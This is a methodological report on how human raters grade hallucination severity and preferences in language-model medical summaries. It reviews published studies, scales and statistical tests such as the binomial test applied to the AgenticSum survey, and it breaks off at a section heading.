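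Another reason the middle of Kim and colleagues' scale is hard to use is that level 2 is "significant" and level 3 is "considerable", and it isn't obvious which is worse. The written descriptions help a little. A significant error may affect decisions but is unlikely to cause harm, while a considerable one could lead to inappropriate decisions. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise applied the scale to language models' answers about 20 published hospital cases. Their agreement was 0.347 for the risk level and 0.272 for the type of hallucination, on an index that runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't correct for chance.

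Some of this disagreement began before anyone chose a risk level, because annotators marked different errors. In one case, about a man with fatigue, bruising and loose teeth, the model had to put the events in order. One annotator objected that it had left out a gastric bypass operation, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another objected to its treatment of two earlier visits to the doctor, and a third to findings it had placed at the wrong time. The missing operation was an omission, but it was still counted as a hallucination because Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination as any misleading medical content.

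*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a World Health Organization scale whose levels are none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Clinicians applied it to mistaken next steps in patients' care. Because the scale rates harm to the patient, raters do not have to define a "severe hallucination", but they still have to decide whether to grade the worst possible outcome or the most likely one.

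Anchors can instead be based on what somebody should do with the text. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* for MedVAL, a method of training language models to check medical text. Level 1 text is safe to use without review, and review is optional at level 2. Level 3 text requires human review and perhaps revision. Level 4 text has to be discarded, regenerated or sent to an expert. These levels are easier to act on than "moderate" or "considerable", though they depend on how much risk a hospital will accept.

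Twelve physicians graded 840 texts for MedVAL, including answers about medication, summaries of X-ray reports and Spanish translations of hospital records. They put 36.7% at level 1, 18.9% at level 2, 18.6% at level 3 and 25.8% at level 4. The researchers had told the language model to include errors of a randomly chosen severity, so these shares don't show how often such models make dangerous errors. At least two physicians graded 90 of the texts. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.848 overall, but it ranged from 0.943 for the translations to 0.560 for summaries of patients' questions.

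The average number of errors rose from 0.14 in level 1 texts to 3.24 in level 4 texts, so a rater who only counted errors would often have reached the right level for these texts. The instructions also told physicians to mark an error only if it affected clinical understanding, decisions or safety. Summary A contains no errors under this rule. Physicians therefore had to judge whether a mistake was important before it was counted as an error and rated for severity, and the reported number of errors depends on that judgment.

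The accuracy question on the PDSQI-9, Croxford and colleagues' nine-question rating form, combines the number of errors with their importance. The best score is 5, for a summary in which the rater can trace every statement to the notes. A 4 allows a statement that doesn't quite match the notes but is still right about diagnosis and treatment. A 3 covers statements in the wrong context, such as a diagnosis that is too specific. One major error lowers the score to 2, and several lower it to 1. The levels from 5 to 2 thus mainly reflect importance, while the step from 2 to 1 reflects number. A separate question covers omissions.

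Nine specialists in medicine, software and data science developed the form over three rounds. In the test with seven physicians, it distinguished summaries by the strongest model from summaries by weaker models told to make mistakes. This was an easy test that any useful form should pass. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between summaries, was 0.867 for the whole form and 0.791 for accuracy. Chance-corrected agreement was lower, at 0.575 and 0.394. The higher figures describe the panel's average score, which is steadier than any one physician's. Most summaries also scored 4 or 5 for accuracy, so there were few clear differences for the raters to agree on.

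Applying these scales to the two arthritis summaries shows how much the anchors matter.

| Scale | What separates the levels | Summary A (five trivial errors) | Summary B (wrong dose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piya and Beheshti, 1 to 5 | Left to the rater, except at the ends | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Asgari and colleagues, minor or major | Effect on diagnosis or management | Five minor errors | One major error |
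| Kim and colleagues, 0 to 5 | Effect on decisions and harm | 0 | 5 |
| Aali and colleagues, 1 to 4 | Action required | 1 | 4 |
| Croxford and colleagues, accuracy, 5 to 1 | Importance, then number | 4 | 2 |
| Bao and colleagues, three grades | Whether a reader would accept it | Unwanted | Unwanted |

Bao and colleagues give the summaries the same grade because anything that contradicts the source is unwanted, whether it concerns a taxi or a dose. This is reasonable for general summaries, but a medical study also needs to distinguish between such errors.

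Clinicians can tend towards higher or lower severity grades even when they use a detailed written scale. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team disagreed with the severity grades of four errors and graded all four higher. The outside clinician used the same written rules but tended to grade lower. The two clinicians graded different errors, so the researchers could not calculate agreement between them, and they made no claim about whether the severity grades were too high or too low.

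### Why averages of severity scores can mislead

Severity scores are ordinal, so the steps between them need not be equal, but averaging the scores treats them as equal. On Kim and colleagues' scale, for example, the step from 0 to 1 is the difference between no impact and minimal impact, while the step from 4 to 5 is the difference between probable harmful decisions and possible death.

Averaging severity scores treats the steps between levels as equal, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose a panel scores ten summaries from each of two systems on a severity scale from 1 to 5. All of System X's summaries get a 3, while System Y gets eight 1s and two 5s. X averages 3.0 and Y averages 1.8, so Y looks safer. But if a hospital considers the harm at the five levels to be 0, 1, 5, 20 and 100, the average harm is 5 for X and 20 for Y. Both these weights and the equal steps assumed by the ordinary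 average are invented.

Comparing averages is safer when one system is worse at every cut-off. If system X has a larger share of summaries than system Y scoring 2 or more, 3 or more, 4 or more, and 5, X will have the higher average under any weights that increase with severity. This is easy to check if researchers report how many scores fell at each level.

Percentage reductions in severity also depend on where the rating scale starts. For the psychiatric note in Piya and Beheshti's study, the average severity was 3.74 for the original summary and 1.91 for the revised one, a fall of 49%. If the same raters had used a scale from 0 to 4, every score would have been one point lower and the fall would have been 67%. Neither percentage shows how much of the danger the revision removed.

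The average also doesn't show how the 23 raters were divided. A score of 1.91 could mean that 21 raters chose 2 and two chose 1, so almost everyone saw slight hallucination. It could also mean that 17 raters chose 1, one chose 2 and five chose 5, so five people thought the revised summary was severely hallucinated. The median, the middle score when all scores are in order, would be 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, making the more worrying result look better. For safety, the share of raters who chose 4 or 5 is more informative than the average or the median.

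### Why raters disagree in the middle

Raters can agree more often at the ends of a scale than in the middle, because at an end they can err in only one direction. Suppose that each rater picks the correct level 60% of the time and each neighbouring level 20% of the time. If a summary deserves a 3, two raters will give the same score with a probability of 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44%. If it deserves a 5, the highest level, the 20% of ratings that would have been one level too high become 5s instead. Each rater then has an 80% chance of choosing 5, and the probability that two raters match rises to 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

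The ends of a severity scale also tend to be easier to define than the middle. Raters can usually agree that a text contains no error, or that an error could kill someone, but the border between low and moderate risk depends on what they imagine happening next. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician graded 20 facts from clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, and matched the joint grade of two language models on 14 of them. The other six grades differed by one step, so every disagreement involved the middle grade. In four of the six, the models graded the fact critical and the clinician graded it supporting.

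Bao and colleagues found the same weakness in their intermediate grades. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.748 when they compared only summaries free of hallucination with those that had unwanted ones. It fell to 0.58 when they treated questionable cases as a separate grade and counted benign ones as free of hallucination. Their grading also combines two different judgments in one scale. "Benign" means that a hallucination is acceptable, while "questionable" means that the rater isn't sure it is a hallucination.

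Merging severity levels does not always improve agreement. When Aali and colleagues reduced their four levels to safe (1 and 2) and unsafe (3 and 4), agreement fell from 0.848 to 0.754. This is likely because a 2 from one rater and a 3 from another is a small disagreement on the four-level scale but a complete one on the two-level scale.

Raters sometimes choose opposite ends of a scale rather than adjacent levels. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users on five aspects of safety. The most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the highest and lowest ratings. Clearer wording for the middle level would not have resolved these disagreements, because the clinicians had different views of what a good response was.

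## Choosing between two texts: what a preference measures

A pairwise preference is a rater's judgment of which of two texts is better. It needs no scale or anchors, and each rater decides what "better" means. One rater may care most about accuracy and another about brevity or tone.

Researchers also ask raters which of two texts contains more hallucination and which one an AI wrote. Raters answer these questions the same way they answer a preference question, by picking a text, and researchers report all three results as percentages, so readers can easily mistake one for another.

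| Question | What settles the answer | What it means if 70% pick the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | The rater's own judgment | Most of these raters liked that text better |
| Which contains more hallucination? | The source note and a definition of hallucination | 70% were right, if the answer key names that text |
| Which did an AI write? | The researchers' records | Raters may have recognised the source, so the blinding may have failed |

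Only the hallucination question has an answer that someone can check against the source note. Piya and Beheshti asked this question, so their raters' choices, unlike preferences, can be right or wrong. But researchers still have to say whether "more" means more errors or worse ones, as the two arthritis summaries showed.

### Two early studies and what followed

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly drew 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public. They gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which had been released three weeks earlier. After removing phrases that revealed the chatbot, they showed each pair of answers in random order to three health professionals from a team of five. The raters had to choose the better answer, then rated both from 1 to 5 for quality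 and empathy. They chose the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The chatbot also scored higher for quality (4.13 against 3.26) and empathy (3.65 against 2.15).

The five raters also co-wrote the paper and did not rate accuracy separately. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The physicians were volunteers replying to strangers, so their answers may be a poor guide to how they write to their own patients.

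In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) compared summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by medical experts. Five radiologists read pairs of radiology summaries, and five hospital physicians read pairs that summarized patients' questions or doctors' progress notes. Each physician compared 100 pairs per task on a five-point scale with "equal" in the middle, judging which summary was more complete, which had less false information and which had less unimportant information. The physicians rated GPT-4's summary better in 36% of their answers, the expert's better in 19%, and the two equal in 45%. These percentages pool the three judgments, and nobody asked the physicians which summary they preferred overall.

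Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies and questioned the conclusion that models outperform experts. Most of the research used a narrow range of documents, mainly radiology reports and intensive care records, while doctors often have to combine many documents written over a long period. The comparison in radiology was also limited because GPT-4 received only the written findings, while the radiologists had written their summaries during routine care and sometimes referred to earlier scans. Van Veen and colleagues therefore told the readers judging the summaries to ignore such references.

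Raters in later studies with designs like that of Ayers and colleagues did not always prefer the chatbot. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions about drug treatment that health professionals, nearly all doctors, had sent to a German hospital's advice service. Three raters preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. Both studies used ChatGPT 3.5, so a change of model probably does not explain the reversal. The questions in the later study were harder, and the researchers entered them in German. The human answers were also much stronger, because the service's staff typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on each one and a senior physician approved it. A chatbot's share of preferences therefore depends heavily on whose answers it is compared with.

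### Choices compared with ratings

Choices are less sensitive than ratings to drift in a rater's standards. A rater may give a mediocre summary a 3 at the start and a similar one a 4 after reading 50 poor ones. When the rater compares two texts side by side, the change in standards affects both.

Experts may also prefer one text over another that they rate almost equally. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, had ten specialists each summarize the research on one question. Three AI systems did the same for all ten questions. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions that colleagues had answered. On a scale from 1 to 10, the experts' summaries averaged 9.14 for correctness, and those by Sonnet, the best of the AI systems, averaged 9.12. The two tied on conciseness at 9.52,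 and their scores for completeness and usefulness did not differ significantly. But the expert's summary was the favourite in 26 of 50 evaluations, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from an even split among the four summaries.

The raters' comments suggest that the rating form missed some of what they valued, such as well-chosen references and clinical judgment. One rater praised a summary for helping readers interpret the data instead of just quoting it.

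The main weakness of a choice is that it doesn't show how much better one text is. Suppose raters prefer System X in 95 of 100 pairs because its wording is neater, but in the other five it changes a weekly dose of methotrexate to a daily one. System X would still be too dangerous to use. A choice also doesn't show whether either text is safe, since raters may be picking the better of two dangerous summaries.

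Van Veen and colleagues tried to fill this gap by analyzing harm separately. They took 71 pairs in which readers had noticed a difference in completeness or correctness, and asked physicians how much harm could follow from using the worse summary instead of the better one. By this measure, the experts' summaries were somewhat more harmful than GPT-4's. But the researchers assumed that the remaining pairs involved no harm. If both summaries of a progress note had left out the same cancer, readers would have called them equally complete, and the analysis would have recorded no harm.

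### What happens to ties

A forced choice makes judges pick a text even when they see no difference, so the same opinions can produce very different preference shares. Van Veen and colleagues allowed ties, and 36% of answers favored GPT-4, 19% favored the expert and 45% were ties. Without a tie option, GPT-4's share would have been anywhere from 36%, if every tied answer had gone to the expert, to 81%, if every one had gone to GPT-4. An even split would have given it 58.5%, and leaving the ties out gives 65% (36 out of 55).

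Raters who see no real difference may choose by length, layout or whichever text they read first, so a forced choice can magnify small biases. It can also reveal a faint but real preference that a rater would otherwise have recorded as a tie. For the hallucination question, forcing a choice makes sense only if the two texts differ, because there is no right answer when neither contains a hallucination.

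An even result is also ambiguous, because evaluators may have seen little difference between the texts or had clear preferences that balanced out. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, six evaluators compared answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease and chose ChatGPT's 48.4% of the time. On some questions, they clearly preferred one answer. All six chose ChatGPT's answer on 12 questions and the doctor's on 17, whereas guessing on every question would have produced about four unanimous choices for each.

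Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by allowing ties and reporting wins, losses and ties separately. If they need a forced choice, they can ask raters how confident they are in each choice.

### From many choices to a ranking

A study that compares several systems may collect hundreds of choices. The Bradley-Terry model turns these into a ranking by giving each system a positive number called its strength. The probability that a rater prefers system P's text to system Q's is P's strength divided by the sum of their strengths.

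Suppose raters make 30 choices for each pair of systems. P beats Q by 20 to 10, Q beats R by 20 to 10, and P beats R by 24 to 6. Strengths of 4 for P, 2 for Q and 1 for R fit these results exactly:

- P against Q: 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, or 20 of 30
- Q against R: 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, or 20 of 30
- P against R: 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5, or 24 of 30

Real results rarely fit so neatly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. With those strengths, each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 44 for P, 30 for Q and 16 for R.

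The model can also estimate the preference between two systems that nobody compared directly. For example, odds of 2 to 1 for P over Q and 2 to 1 for Q over R multiply to 4 to 1 for P over R, which is an 80% chance that P is preferred. This saves a lot of work, since ten systems make 45 pairs. In the simplest version, a tie counts as half a win for each side.

Only the ratios between strengths matter. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions, and they don't show whether all three systems are excellent or all three are dangerous. The model also assumes that a single ranking underlies the choices, which may not be true if raters want different things. Suppose ten raters rank the systems P, Q, R, another ten rank them Q, R, P, and another ten R, P, Q. Then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by 20 to 10. Every system has 30 wins, so the model gives them equal strengths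 and wrongly predicts a 15 to 15 split for every pair.

Some studies ask raters to pick a favourite from three or more texts, which doesn't show which text they would prefer in each pair. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, a study of questions from autistic patients in Chinese, physicians received 336 of 717 votes, ChatGPT 250 and a second chatbot, ERNIE Bot, 131. The two chatbots may have split the votes of people who liked chatbot answers. In a two-way vote, ChatGPT would have beaten the physicians by 381 to 336 if everyone who chose ERNIE Bot had ranked ChatGPT second, but would have lost by 467 to 250 if they had all ranked the physicians second.

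### Order and length

Some raters may favour whichever text they read first. If raters would otherwise split evenly between two systems, and coming first adds ten percentage points, a new system whose text always comes first will get 60% of the choices without being any better. Randomising the order stops this from systematically helping either system. In a study with many raters and only a few pairs, the order needs to be randomised separately for each rater, because a single shuffle for the whole panel would give the same text in each pair the advantage with every rater. Reporting how often raters chose the first text would show how large the effect was.

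Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't control for their length. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, the chatbot's share of preferences fell to 71.4% when the physician's answer was longer than the physicians' median, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter of physicians' answers. They concluded that the chatbot did better even against the longest answers. But that quarter included answers of only about 62 words, so many of them were still much shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

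Raters may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, so the preference is not necessarily a bias. Several studies suggest that extra length helps short answers more than long ones. *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* found a moderate correlation of 0.36 between length and quality ratings, driven mainly by the specialists' answers, whose median length was 47 words. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, longer replies from clinicians were more satisfying, but length made no clear difference for AI replies, which were almost six times as long on average. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* covers only AI answers, which ranged from 227 to 582 words. The longer ones got slightly lower quality ratings (a correlation of −0.24), and length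 had no relation to accuracy.

Expert raters also do not always prefer the longer text. In the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, the chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words and the physicians' answers 77, but the raters preferred the physicians' answer in almost every comparison.

Researchers can reduce the problem by matching lengths in advance. For example, Van Veen and colleagues told GPT-4 to summarize a patient's question in 15 words or fewer. Its summaries were close to the experts' in average length on all three tasks, so GPT-4's advantage in completeness did not come simply from writing more.

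AI text is sometimes the shorter one. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the AI summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' averaged 204. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness, and the median total scores were equal. A rater choosing between two such summaries would have to decide whether completeness or conciseness mattered more.

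### Style and liking one's own text

Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, tested how much preferences depend on the reader. For 200 CT scans of cancer patients, they compared the radiologist's original impression (the short conclusion of a radiology report) with two written by AI. One came from a commercial system trained on two to five years of the same radiologists' reports. The other came from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model that was given detailed instructions but not trained on those reports.

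The raters did not know which impression came from where. The four radiologists who had written the originals each judged their own 50 cases, at least six months later. Three other radiologists and three oncologists judged 80 cases each. Everyone picked one favourite per case, and the differences that Phadke and colleagues report work out to these shares:

| Raters | Original impression | AI trained on local reports | General-purpose AI |
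|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

Both groups of radiologists disliked the general-purpose model's impressions, which averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 34 for those from the locally trained system. They rated these impressions about 1.3 out of 3 for conciseness and the other two types at least 2.7. The oncologists found the longer impressions slightly clearer but no more useful, and had no significant preference among the three. A panel of radiologists alone would have missed the oncologists' view, although oncologists are among the people who act on such reports.

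The radiologists liked one AI system's text about as much as a human colleague's, so their results are not a general judgment of AI writing. Training on local reports may have taught that system their preferred length and phrasing. Several authors work or have worked for the company that sells it. The researchers deliberately gave the raters no training, to record each group's real preferences.

The original radiologists favoured their own impressions over the locally trained system's by nine percentage points, while the independent radiologists were almost evenly divided. We would expect this if people prefer their own text even when nobody tells them it is theirs, but the nine-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) and came from only four people. They may also have preferred their own impressions without recognising them. A radiologist who thought a small cyst worth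 mentioning in 2023 will probably still think so when reading the case again, and will find an impression that omits it less complete. Blinding cannot remove that advantage, but Lozano and colleagues avoided it by never giving specialists the question they had answered themselves.

Even within one group, raters often disagreed about particular cases. Radiologists as a group clearly disliked the general-purpose impressions. But when two independent radiologists judged the same case, their chance-corrected agreement on the favourite was only 0.03, so one's favourite was almost no help in predicting the other's.

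### Recognising the source

Ratings can change with what people believe about the author. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison by Ayers and colleagues with online participants, who were sometimes given false information about the author. Participants rated answers as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of the real author. Chatbot answers that participants thought a physician had written received the highest ratings.

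Van Veen and colleagues standardised capitals, punctuation and line breaks to make the source harder to recognise. Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters which text an AI wrote and comparing their accuracy with chance. It is best to ask this after the preference question, so that raters aren't thinking about the source when they choose.

In the headache study, raters correctly identified the human summary in 32 of 50 attempts (64%). Guessing among the four summaries would have been right 25% of the time. Seven of the eight comments that cited expert opinion or judgment came with a correct identification, while comments about conciseness were evenly split between right and wrong ones. All four comments that mentioned mistakes typical of AI, such as describing the summary itself as a systematic review, came with correct identifications. Typing and grammar errors also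 helped raters recognize some of the human summaries.

Krichevsky and colleagues' blinding failed almost completely. Their three raters identified the chatbot's answers in 98.6% to 100% of cases, so a dislike of AI advice could have influenced their preferences. This does not prove that the preferences were biased, because the same error could have led a rater to reject an answer and to recognise it as a chatbot's. One chatbot answer, for example, described tazobactam, a drug given with certain antibiotics, as a sedative. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether raters who guessed the source wrongly still preferred the physicians' text, but these raters made too few wrong guesses for that.

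Raters can also be confident and mistaken. One reader in Van Veen and colleagues' study blamed GPT-4 for inventing a urinary tract infection that had come from the medical expert's summary.

### Do clinicians ever prefer the less accurate text?

Preferences and correctness ratings probably diverge in some cases, but the evidence is thin. The clearest evidence comes from Phadke and colleagues' study, whose independent radiologists rated the general-purpose model's impressions slightly more correct than the originals (2.88 against 2.80 out of 3, p = 0.04), yet chose the originals as their favourite three times as often. The difference in correctness is small, and when two of these radiologists rated the same case, their correctness scores hardly agreed beyond chance. In the optional comments, half the reasons for a preference concerned the level of detail, and factual errors did not form a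 separate theme.

Raters can also prefer an answer they rated lower for quality. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, one person asked about a lump, a headache and a sore neck after running into a metal bar. All three raters preferred the chatbot's answer, although they gave the physician's a higher average for quality (4.67 against 4.33). The chatbot's answer scored twice as high for empathy. Quality covers more than accuracy, so this case doesn't show that the preferred answer was less accurate.

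Some inaccuracies may make a text read better. One patient in Van Veen and colleagues' data asked about "diabetes and neuropathy", and the medical expert shortened this to "diabetic neuropathy", meaning nerve damage caused by diabetes. The patient had not said that one caused the other. GPT-4 kept the patient's wording, and readers favoured such literal summaries in some cases but not others.

Patients and other lay readers are less able to notice errors, so their preferences are even weaker evidence of accuracy. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, lay volunteers ranked chatbot answers well above urologists' answers, while two experts found no significant difference in accuracy.

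The strongest evidence that clinicians prefer accurate text comes from the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, who asked their raters directly about factual errors. Depending on the rater, 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers had errors, compared with 6% to 17% of the physicians'. The raters also generally preferred the physicians' answers, although this may be partly because they recognized the chatbot's. The most experienced rater preferred the physician's answer in all 70 cases but found an error in 12 of those answers, and found none in 31 of the chatbot's. If any of the 12 was paired with one of the 31, this rater preferred the answer with the error. Some of the physicians' "errors" were omissions, which a rater might reasonably forgive.

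Totals like these cannot answer the question because they don't show which pairs contained which errors. A direct test would use pairs where a careful check found an error in exactly one text. Clinicians would choose the text they prefer without being prompted to look for errors, and the researchers would count how often they chose the one with the error.

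## Correct guesses, the binomial test and paired severity scores

The question of which text contains more hallucination has a right answer, so researchers can report the share of raters who got it right, which Piya and Beheshti call correct-guess accuracy. They reported it for three notes, together with severity ratings from the same 23 raters. The numbers are small enough to recompute by hand, and readers can also use them to work out how the raters split, which the paper doesn't state directly.

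### The AgenticSum rater study

AgenticSum, the system being tested, first shortens the source note to the sentences with the highest relevance scores, then uses a language model to summarize them. It checks each sentence of the summary against the source note and rewrites those that fail, repeating both steps until the scores settle, no new problems appear or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. In the survey, the competing summary, which the paper calls the draft, came from a language model working without these checks.

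Of the 23 people who completed the online survey, ten had a master's degree, five had a bachelor's degree and four had an MBBS (the basic medical degree in Britain, India and many other countries) or an equivalent. The other four had a doctorate, which could be a PhD, a doctorate in public health or an MD, so probably four to eight raters had a medical degree. The paper does not break the answers down by degree.

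Each rater read a psychiatric note, a cardiopulmonary note (about the heart and lungs) and an oncology note. Below each note were the draft and AgenticSum's revision, in random order. The rater first picked the summary with more content that the note did not support, and then rated each summary from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe hallucination). The whole panel therefore produced 69 choices and 138 ratings. These are the published results:

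| Note | Correct-guess accuracy | Mean severity, draft | Mean severity, revision | Effect size | p-value for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 91.3% | 3.74 | 1.91 | 0.905 | < 0.001 |
| Cardiopulmonary | 78.3% | 3.91 | 2.09 | 0.800 | 0.005 |
| Oncology | 87.0% | 4.13 | 1.96 | 0.909 | < 0.001 |

The paper also reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in severity on every note. Each of the 23 raters accounts for 4.35 percentage points, so the accuracies must mean that 21, 18 and 20 raters picked the draft.

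### Two definitions of a correct guess

Piya and Beheshti define correct-guess accuracy in two ways. In the main text, it is the percentage of raters who correctly identify the more hallucinated summary, which compares the raters with an answer key. In the results table caption and the appendix, it is the proportion who identify the same summary as more hallucinated, which measures agreement among the raters.

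The two definitions of accuracy give the same number only if the answer key is right. On the cardiopulmonary note, 18 raters picked the draft and five picked the revision. If the draft did contain more hallucination, accuracy is 78.3% under both definitions. If a careful check showed that the revision contained more, accuracy would fall to 5 out of 23, or 21.7%, under the first definition but stay at 78.3% under the second.

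Guessing also affects the two measures differently. If all 23 raters tossed a coin, they would match an answer key 50% of the time on average. But the share who pick the more popular summary is always at least 52.2%, because one of the two summaries must get at least 12 of the 23 votes. With coin tosses, that share would average 58.4%, so a panel that knew nothing would seem to do slightly better than chance.

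### Where the answer key came from

In the answer key, the draft is the more hallucinated summary for all three notes. The paper justifies this by saying that every draft had some hallucinated content and that the revision "aimed to reduce such errors". That doesn't establish that the revisions had fewer errors, since rewriting can introduce new ones. The paper does not describe anyone outside the panel counting the errors in both summaries. Without such a count, the answer key rests on the assumption that AgenticSum reduces hallucination, which the survey was supposed to test.

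The key is probably still right. The paper's appendix includes a psychiatric note with a draft and a revision, though it doesn't specify whether the raters saw this pair. The patient, a man with major depression and severe nausea, has had two sessions of electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). The draft gives him a history of car accidents, names a doctor who is not in the note, says he plans to try a first round of ECT, and describes his physical examination as normal although the note lists several abnormal findings. The revision corrects all four errors. Both versions describe his behaviour as cooperative and his thinking as "linear and goal-directed", neither of which is in the printed note. The draft therefore has more unsupported statements, and a rater who counted them would choose it.

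This example also shows that a correct guess can reveal little about safety. According to the note, the nausea had led the man to suicidal thoughts with a specific plan the night before, although he no longer had active suicidal thoughts. Neither summary mentions this. A rater could correctly identify the draft as the more hallucinated text, and the revision would still omit what the next doctor most needs to know. The raters were not asked to consider omissions.

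The drafts in the survey may also have been worse than usual. In the same study, an automatic judge rated summaries from a much larger collection of hospital notes for hallucination, also from 1 to 5. The underlying language model averaged 2.11 on its own and AgenticSum averaged 1.88, a gap of 0.23, compared with the human raters' gaps of 1.83, 1.82 and 2.17. The judge may have been less sensitive than people, or seeing the summaries side by side may have led the raters to exaggerate the difference. But if the researchers chose notes with obviously bad drafts, the raters had an easier task than a doctor checking everyday output.

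### The binomial test

A binomial test compares a count of choices with the count expected at a fixed chance rate, which is usually one half for a forced choice between two texts.

If n raters each pick the draft with probability p, the probability that exactly k of them pick it is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the probability of one pattern of votes, such as the first 18 raters picking the draft and the last five picking the revision. C(n, k) is the number of patterns with k votes for the draft. For example, there are 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 ways to choose which two of 23 raters picked the revision.

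When p is one half, every pattern is equally likely, so the test only requires counting. Twenty-three raters with two options each can produce 2²³ = 8,388,608 patterns. For the cardiopulmonary note, the result was five votes for the revision, so we need the number of patterns with five or fewer:

| Votes for the revision | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 253 |
| 3 | 1,771 |
| 4 | 8,855 |
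| 5 | 33,649 |
| Total | 44,552 |

Dividing 44,552 by 8,388,608 gives 0.0053, which matches the published p-value of 0.005, so the published value is one-sided. A two-sided test also counts the equally lopsided results in which 18 or more raters pick the revision, which doubles the p-value to 0.011.

The two-sided value is the better one to report. If 18 of 23 raters had instead found more hallucination in AgenticSum's revision, that would have been an important result, and nobody would have dismissed it as luck. The two-sided value is also the only one that fits the paper's second definition of accuracy, which doesn't specify in advance which summary the raters should agree on. The finding is significant with either value, and it remains significant if we multiply the two-sided p-value by three to get 0.032, a common correction for testing three notes.

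The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test would have mattered more if the vote had been closer. With 23 raters, 16 votes are enough for significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.047), but a two-sided test requires 17 (p = 0.035).

### Exact intervals

The same binomial formula also provides a confidence interval for the true rate, if we let p vary.

For 18 votes out of 23, the 95% interval for the true rate of picking the draft runs from 56.3% to 92.5%. If the true rate were 56.3%, a panel of 23 would produce 18 or more such votes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 92.5%, the panel would produce 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At rates outside this range, a result that extreme would be even rarer. Statisticians call the interval exact because it comes from the binomial formula rather than a bell-curve approximation, which can be poor for small panels.

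| Note | Picked the draft | One-sided p | Two-sided p | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 21 of 23 | 0.00003 | 0.00007 | 72.0% to 98.9% |
| Cardiopulmonary | 18 of 23 | 0.0053 | 0.011 | 56.3% to 92.5% |
| Oncology | 20 of 23 | 0.00024 | 0.00049 | 66.4% to 97.2% |

The intervals overlap substantially, so the study provides little evidence that hallucinations are harder to spot in cardiopulmonary notes than in psychiatric ones. The difference in accuracy comes from three raters. Accuracy on the cardiopulmonary note was 78.3%, but the lower end of its interval is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

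### Births, tea and wine

In 1710 John Arbuthnot applied the test to 82 years of London birth records, which showed more boys than girls born in every year. If either sex were equally likely to be ahead in any year, the probability of this result would be 1 in 2⁸². Statisticians now call his method a sign test because it uses only the direction of each difference.

Ronald Fisher made forced choices famous in 1935 with an experiment on a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. The text reprinted in Brown University's *A Puzzle of Sir Ronald A. Fisher* describes his proposal to give her eight cups in random order, four made each way. Because she knew there were four of each, a guess would be one of 70 possible sets of four, and the probability of getting every cup right by chance was 1 in 70, or 0.014. If a separate coin toss had decided how each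 cup was made, the probability would have been 1 in 256. The chance rate therefore depends on how the samples are chosen and what the tasters know about them.

The food industry routinely uses forced choices. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Directional Difference Test* (2008) describes how to test whether people perceive a difference between two products in one specified attribute, such as sweetness. AWRI's *Paired Comparison*, a short guide for wine tastings, accepts seven correct answers out of eight as significant. The one-sided p-value is 0.035, the same as for the eight coin tosses earlier in this report.

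A one-sided test is easier to defend for wine than for AgenticSum. In the AWRI procedure, the organisers know from chemistry which sample is higher in the attribute, for example because it contains more sugar, so picking the other sample is a mistake. Piya and Beheshti had no such measurement. The closest equivalent would be to plant known errors in a copy of a clean summary. The correct answer would then be certain, although planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones language models make on their own.

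### What follows if the raters were not all guessing

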